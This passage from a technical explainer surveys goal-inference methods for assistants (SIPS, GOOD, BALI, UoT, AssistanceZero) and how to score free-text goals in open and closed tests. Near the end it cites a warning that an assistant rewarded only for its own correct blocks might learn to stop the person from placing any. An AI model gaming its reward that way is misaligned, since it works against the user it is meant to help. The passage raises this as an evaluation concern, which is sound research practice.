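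Rejected requests are also candidates for new intents. A useful log entry contains the user's words, the scores of the nearest labels, the assistant's response and what the user did next. Someone who knows the product can then separate unsupported requests from supported ones that the detector rejected by mistake. Counting the users who want something is better than counting the messages that mention it, since one frustrated customer may ask five times.

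When developers add an intent, they need to choose the threshold again. If the kitchen robot's developers add cornflour to its options, "not listed" is no longer the right answer to a request for cornflour, so any such request in the calibration data needs a new label. The robot will also start to confuse cornflour with flour, so it will now ask a question in response to some requests for flour that it used to fulfil at once.

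## How to let a system propose goals and how to score its answers

Even after a robot notices that no listed dish fits, it doesn't know what the cook is making. It can ask, or it can propose its own candidates while it watches. Letting it propose candidates makes evaluation harder, because the tester can no longer score an answer by looking it up in a list.

### Propose, weigh and discard

Open-ended SIPS (sequential inverse plan search), which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built for Block Words, works without going through a list. After each action it observes, it repeats three steps:

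- Propose a few new words that would complete the letters stacked so far.
- Weigh every word under consideration by how well it explains the person's actions.
- Discard words by drawing a small sample in proportion to the weights, so that poor explanations tend to disappear.

This is a particle filter, with each word as one particle. The weight of a newly proposed word $g$ is:

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(\text{actions} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

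The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule. Dividing by $Q(g)$, the probability that the proposer would suggest $g$, stops a word from gaining an advantage just because the proposer is likely to suggest it.

In the paper's example, someone has stacked the letters I, N and K, which suggests "pink". Then they put the T on top of the P. A person spelling "pink" needs the P next and would have to take the T off again, so "pink" loses most of its weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter gives "pink" 60% and "sink" 40%, and that the T had been covering the S. If moving the T onto the P has a probability of 0.02 under "pink" and 0.5 under "sink", "pink" falls to 6%. If the filter then draws two words using the new weights, "pink" is missing from the draw 89% of the time.

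The weighing step can only weigh words that the proposer suggests. In one scenario the correct word was "chump", but the actions also suggested "jump" and "hump". Most human participants didn't think of "chump" until the last step, and SIPS with two particles didn't propose it until then either. A model that considered every word in the dictionary gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being a particular word, a system that makes two proposals per step over ten steps will propose that word in only 18% of runs, compared with 99% if it makes fifty per step.

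### The Block Words experiment

One hundred people each watched 8 of the 16 scenarios, with no list of possible words. They typed as many guesses as they liked and could delete them later. If one of $n$ guesses was right, they earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by $n$, the same rule as the precision measure in goal recognition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues excluded 175 of the 800 responses, mostly because the participant had added guesses without deleting any.

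The table compares three models. Similarity is the overlap between a model's probabilities and people's guesses, divided by their union, so identical distributions score 1. The guesses of two random halves of the participants had a similarity of 0.44, which is roughly the most a model could reach.

| Model | Similarity to people | Average probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
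| Exact inference over the whole dictionary | 0.31 | 15% | 7.3 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 particles | 0.35 | 15–18% | 0.08 |
| Open-ended SIPS, 50 particles | 0.34 | 18% | 0.95 |
| Proposals without weighing, 50 samples | 0.32 | 15% | 0.003 |

The gain in speed is large, but the differences in similarity are small. The researchers also chose the settings of SIPS, including its proposer, to match the same people's guesses, which gives SIPS some advantage over exact inference.

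SIPS, an approximation, gave the true word a higher probability than exact inference did. This can happen because exact inference is best only if its assumptions about people and words are right. SIPS favors words that complete the letters already stacked, and this bias probably helps in scenarios like these.

The paper also measures the proposer's contribution separately from that of the weighing step, a practice worth copying. A crude proposer that completed any tower on the table gave the true word a probability of about 7% on its own, and up to 16% once SIPS weighed its proposals. With the best proposer, the probability rose from about 15% to 18%.

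None of this tests a goal outside the system's range, because the true word was always in the dictionary. If someone had spelled a surname missing from the dictionary, SIPS would have returned the nearest dictionary word instead.

### Goals expressed in sentences

A language model can propose goals that are not on any predefined list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses one to extend assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. In an ordinary assistance game, the person has one fixed preference from a known set, but in an *open-universe assistance game*, the person has a set of goals that changes. Someone might start with "buy cake ingredients", then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and later add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the robot satisfies.

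Their method, GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue), uses the same three steps as SIPS. A language model reads the conversation and proposes lists of goals, then removes the ones that no longer fit. To rank the rest, it compares them in pairs and says which is more likely, or that both are equally likely or equally unlikely. A clear win adds two points to the winner's wins and two to the loser's losses, while a tie adds to both lists' wins or to both lists' losses. The score is:

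$$\frac{\text{wins} + 1}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + 2}$$

GOOD treats a list as certain enough to act on if its score is at least 0.85 and the variance is low. A list with no losses needs three clear wins to reach 0.85, and its score is then 0.875.

Two features let GOOD reject every goal it has proposed. The answer "equally unlikely" lowers both scores, so a bad list can't succeed just by being compared with worse ones. A permanent placeholder for an undefined "other" goal also serves as a catch-all hypothesis. The paper doesn't report how often GOOD correctly falls back on this placeholder, which would be the closest measure to out-of-scope recall for a system of this kind.

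#### Results in three domains

An earlier version of the paper, *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, covered grocery shopping and a simulated household robot, and the 2026 revision added coding. A language model plays the user, following a written profile, such as that of a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who wants to bake a cake. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat two baselines that used the conversation without tracking goals, at a slightly higher cost per round.

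GOOD's win over a baseline is weaker evidence than it seems, because the best of its seven versions had a better chance of winning than any one version chosen beforehand. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but the scoring instructions penalised any system that didn't display its goals, so the baselines could hardly have done well.

In a smaller but more informative test, Ma and colleagues treated the answers to 30 multiple-choice questions as goals. In one condition, the candidate goals were 20 rephrasings of the five answer choices, so four of the 20 were always right. In the other, a language model generated ten candidates from the question alone.

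| Ranking method | Right answer guaranteed | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 100% | 33% |
| Asking for the most likely goal (two models) | 59–63% | 32–34% |
| Asking for a probability for each goal (two models) | 56–61% | 27–33% |

The closed condition shows a 37-point advantage for pairwise comparison that almost vanishes in the open one. A system that proposes goals is right only if it proposes the right goal and then ranks it first:

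$$\text{accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection}$$

Coverage is the share of cases in which the true goal is among the proposals, and selection is how often the system picks the true goal when it is there. If pairwise comparison still selected perfectly, coverage was only about 33%, and a better ranking method could not have helped. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report coverage. The questions may also be unusually hard to answer without the answer choices, since a model that answered them directly, without a goal list, scored 37%.

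### One cooking task with and without the list

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about the effect of a goal list. Its system, BALI (bidirectional action-language inference), helps a person cook. The person states a preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and takes the first step, then takes turns with BALI. A language model summarises what has happened so far and keeps a ranked list of likely dishes. BALI plans a few steps ahead and chooses an action that suits those dishes and the stated preferences.

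BALI can also ask questions such as "Do you want something warm or chilled?" It asks when the entropy over its proposed dishes exceeds a threshold that is highest just after the previous question. Like any system that uses an entropy rule, it will not ask if it is confident in a wrong proposal.

The simulated cook makes one of 30 recipes, which fall into six types: pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie and parfait. A recipe takes 23 steps on average. The researchers paired 50 preferences, kept the 967 pairs that had at least one recipe in common, and picked one such recipe for each pair. The robot gets the list of 30 recipes in the closed condition but has to propose the dish without it in the open condition.

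Mistakes are the robot's extra steps compared with the true recipe. Top-1 accuracy is the share of time steps at which the robot's best guess is right, and top-3 accuracy is the share at which one of its three best guesses is right. GOOD and BALI used the small language model in these rows.

| System | Mistakes, open | Mistakes, closed | Top-1, open | Top-1, closed | Top-3, open | Top-3, closed |
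|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 6.20 | 56.4% | 53.5% | 87.3% | 83.9% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 6.21 | 45.4% | 51.2% | 74.9% | 83.1% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 4.98 | 56.7% | 49.1% | 89.8% | 82.1% |
| BALI | 4.90 | 1.92 | 57.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| BALI with questions | 4.10 | 1.64 | 75.2% | 64.0% | 98.8% | 90.3% |

The list cut mistakes by 46 to 63%. A developer who tested BALI only with the list would expect about two mistakes per meal but get about five without it. The list also reversed the ranking of GOOD and the small language model alone. GOOD made fewer mistakes than the model in the closed condition and slightly more in the open one.

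Two other comparisons in the paper don't isolate the effect of the list, because the algorithm changes along with it. A baseline that ignores language and uses only the cook's actions went from 11.75 mistakes in the closed condition, where it used a planning method that needs stored procedures for each dish, to 2.12 in the open one, where it ranked actions by the probability a language model assigned them. The best closed version of BALI made 0.12 mistakes, or none when it could ask questions, but besides the list it had stored procedures for every recipe and a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences.

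#### Does looser matching explain the accuracy?

Accuracy is much harder to interpret, because more information should not make a system worse at naming the dish. With the list, GOOD made far fewer mistakes but identified the dish less often. BALI's top-3 accuracy fell by 9 points, and with questions, its top-1 accuracy fell by 11 points.

A difference in how guesses are matched to the true goal could explain this. In the closed condition, a guess is one of the 30 recipes, so a program can compare it with the true one. In the open condition, the guess is free text, and a person or a program has to decide whether "pasta with tomatoes" counts as the recorded recipe. Ghose and colleagues define accuracy as correctly identifying the goal, but their definition doesn't include a matching rule.

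The choice of rule could greatly affect measured accuracy. Suppose a robot always knows the type of dish but has no idea which of five recipes of that type the cook is making. If it had to name the recipe, its top-1 accuracy would be 20% and its top-3 accuracy 60%. If naming the type were enough, both would be 100%. The count of extra steps caused by its mistakes would be the same under either rule, because it doesn't depend on what the robot calls the dish.

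The language-model baselines fit this explanation only in part. With the list, the large model became more accurate and the small model less accurate, whereas a looser rule in the open condition should have favoured both models there. The large model may have given more specific names, which are harder to match. That would also explain why it was less accurate than the small model in the open condition although it made fewer mistakes. Both baselines are doubtful evidence, though, because they were instructed to return only an action, and their description leaves out how they produced a guess about the dish.

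Another possibility is that a small model handles a list of 30 badly. Even much stronger models do worse with long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right option 98.5% of the time from 5 options, 77.5% from 160 and 49% from 640. Phi-4-mini, the small model in the BALI experiment, was right about 0% of the time with 640. Even if a small model handles the list badly, the list could still reduce mistakes by showing the robot which steps occur in none of the recipes.

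Looser matching therefore seems a likely cause of at least part of the pattern, but it's impossible to be sure from the published numbers. One of those numbers also looks wrong. With questions in the open condition, the last incorrect guess reportedly came within the first 6 to 7% of the interaction, which would make the robot right at more than 90% of time steps, but the reported figure is 75%. Until the researchers clarify this, the count of mistakes is the more reliable measure of the list's effect.

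### Other paired comparisons

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, tested language models that find an answer by asking questions, as in the game Twenty Questions. With direct prompting, the open and closed instructions were identical except that the closed ones included the list of possible answers. The researchers' own method (UoT) chooses questions that split the remaining candidates about evenly. In the open condition it has to generate its own candidates, 5 or 10 at a time. These are GPT-4's success rates on four of the five datasets:

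| Task | Possible answers | Direct, open | Direct, closed | UoT, open | UoT, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, common things | 111 | 48.6% | 50.5% | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| Twenty Questions, wider range of objects | 1,854 | 16.5% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Medical diagnosis | 5 | 44.2% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 97.0% |
| Car and laptop faults | 153 | 38.4% | 43.7% | 43.5% | 67.3% |

GPT-4 is an old model, so its absolute success rates matter less than the differences between conditions. Giving it a list of the possible diseases more than doubled its success in diagnosis. But there were five diseases and five turns, and a wrong guess seems to have used up only a turn. If so, a program that named one disease per turn would succeed every time without asking about any symptoms. This makes the 91% success rate with the list much less impressive, and the rate without the list a better guide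 to whether GPT-4 can diagnose.

The list also affected UoT's measured advantage over direct prompting. For car and laptop faults, the advantage was 24 points with the list and 5 without it. For the wider range of objects, it was 7 points with the list and 12 without it, so a closed test doesn't always exaggerate a method's advantage.

GPT-4 also played the person answering the questions. Hu and colleagues had people check a tenth of the records. All the final verdicts were right, but about 6% of the intermediate answers in Twenty Questions were wrong. If errors are independent, a game of 20 questions has a 73% chance of containing at least one. A wrong answer can make a method that eliminates candidates discard the true one, so simulated users' errors limit scores in both conditions.

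A newer test, *TRACE* (2026), measures how well systems recommend places to tourists based on preferences the tourists express in a dialogue. A language model's first choice was right in 53% of cases with a closed set of candidates and 13% with an open one. The best method without a language model fell from 26% to 10%, so the language model's lead shrank from 28 points to 3. Adding information about which places are near each other reduced the language model's accuracy from 13% to 8% in the open test but made no difference in the closed one (54%), so a developer who ran only the closed test would have seen no reason to leave that information out.

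### Helping without naming the goal

An assistant may never need to put the goal into words. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The building area has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types (counting air), and they estimate there are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A neural network predicts the probability of each block type at each position, and the assistant plans its moves from those predictions instead of from a list of possible houses.

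The evaluation measures how many blocks still differ from the intended house and how much work the person had to do. With a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and placed about 26% of the house itself. In a study with real players, people needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when building alone. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

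The houses in the test were new to the assistant, so it did more than remember familiar ones. But every house was a grid of known blocks, so the possible goals formed a vast closed set, like the weightings in the cup-moving task. The researchers also assigned the houses that players built. If a player had wanted to build the roof without help, a grid could not have represented that preference, and the assistant would still have scored higher for building the roof itself.

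### Four ways to score a free-text goal

Exact matching works for Block Words, where every goal has one spelling. When answers are sentences, it rejects good ones, such as "oatmeal with berries" when the recorded goal is "fruit oatmeal". A tester can write several accepted wordings in advance, as Ma and colleagues did with their four rephrasings, but that list is also closed, and a system can always express the same goal in words that aren't on it.

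Some testers measure the probability a model assigns to the recorded goal's wording, which avoids having to match the model's answer to that goal. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) points out that this makes the score depend too much on the length of the wording. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.5, a two-word goal gets 25% and a six-word goal gets 1.6%, however well the model understood either goal.

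That benchmark uses a language model as a judge instead. The judge receives the predicted goal, the recorded goal and the cues in the scene, and scores the prediction 1 for "very relevant", 0.5 for "borderline relevant" or 0 for "irrelevant". The judge is meant to be flexible, because several goals may suit the same scene. This flexibility makes sense for an assistant that offers suggestions, but when the task is to infer what someone actually wants, it can reward a guess that is plausible but false, such as pancakes for a cook who has taken out flour to make dumplings.

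A judge's errors also shrink the differences between systems. If it accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, a system with a true accuracy $a$ will score:

$$m = s\,a + f\,(1 - a)$$

If a judge accepts $s = 90\%$ of correct guesses and $f = 10\%$ of wrong ones, true accuracies of 30% and 80% are measured as 34% and 74%. A tester can estimate $f$ by pairing each guess with the recorded goal from another, randomly chosen trial and counting how often the judge accepts the pair. With BALI's 30 recipes, a judge that required the exact recipe would accept about 3% of these mismatched pairs, while one that accepted any dish of the right type would accept about 17%. This check would show whether loose matching inflated the open-ended scores.

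Agreement with human scores is the usual evidence that a model judge works, but papers often provide too little data to establish it. Ma and colleagues report correlations between human and model scores of 0.99 for shopping carts and 0.85 for the robot's actions. Both figures can be reproduced from the average scores of three methods. With only three pairs of scores, unrelated numbers would reach a correlation of 0.85 or more about 18% of the time.

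The individual scores show less agreement between people and the judge than the correlations suggest. People rated the actions of the two main versions of GOOD almost equally, at 63% and 62%, while the judge gave them 76% and 48%. When rating conversations, people and the judge disagreed in both domains about which version was better. They agreed that both versions were better than the baseline, so the judge may be good enough to detect large differences.

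Human judgement has its own problems. The raters in that study compared transcripts with a written profile, so they could only assess whether an outcome suited the description. A real user is the only person who knows their goal, and the system may influence what they report. In BALI's three trials with real people, participants named their dish at the end, after the robot had fetched ingredients for it. Someone who began with a vague wish for something quick might have adopted the robot's idea, and the trial would then count as a correct inference.

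Scoring an assistant by how well it helps avoids questions about how the goal is worded, but an assistant can be useful without understanding the goal. In Minecraft, for example, it can dig the foundation of almost any house while knowing little about the design. An assistant can also infer the goal correctly but help badly because it plans poorly. The score should also cover what the person and the assistant achieve together. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded only for its own correct blocks might learn to keep the person from placing any.

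For a robot that acts, it seems best to score mainly whether its help succeeds, and to use a judge's rating of the goal it inferred to explain failures. When a system outputs only a sentence, the practical choice is usually to score it with a judge whose error rate has been measured, and to have people rate a random sample as a check.

### Designing a paired test

A good comparison of closed and open-ended conditions changes only the list of possible goals. Both conditions should use the same system, language model, simulated or real people, and matching rule. For BALI, that would mean treating the closed condition's guesses as free text and giving all the guesses to a judge that doesn't know which condition they came from. Scoring every guess twice, once for the exact recipe and once for the type of dish, would show how much the matching rule affects the scores.

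The tester should save all the system's proposals as well as its final answer. The tester can then report coverage and selection separately, and see whether a failure calls for a better proposer or a better way of weighing the proposals. The report should give the number of proposals alongside coverage, because a system that proposes 500 dishes will include most of the right ones. With real participants, the tester should record the goal before the system does anything, and note any later change of mind.

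Another useful condition, which neither the BALI nor the UoT experiments include, would give the system a list that omits the true goal and let it propose others. A cookbook of 29 recipes might help the robot by showing what kind of dish to expect, or it might keep the robot from thinking of the thirtieth. Comparing the results with those from the no-list condition would show which effect is stronger. The tester should also include some behaviour with no clear goal, such as a person tidying up at random, because a system that can always propose another goal may never conclude that the goal is unclear.
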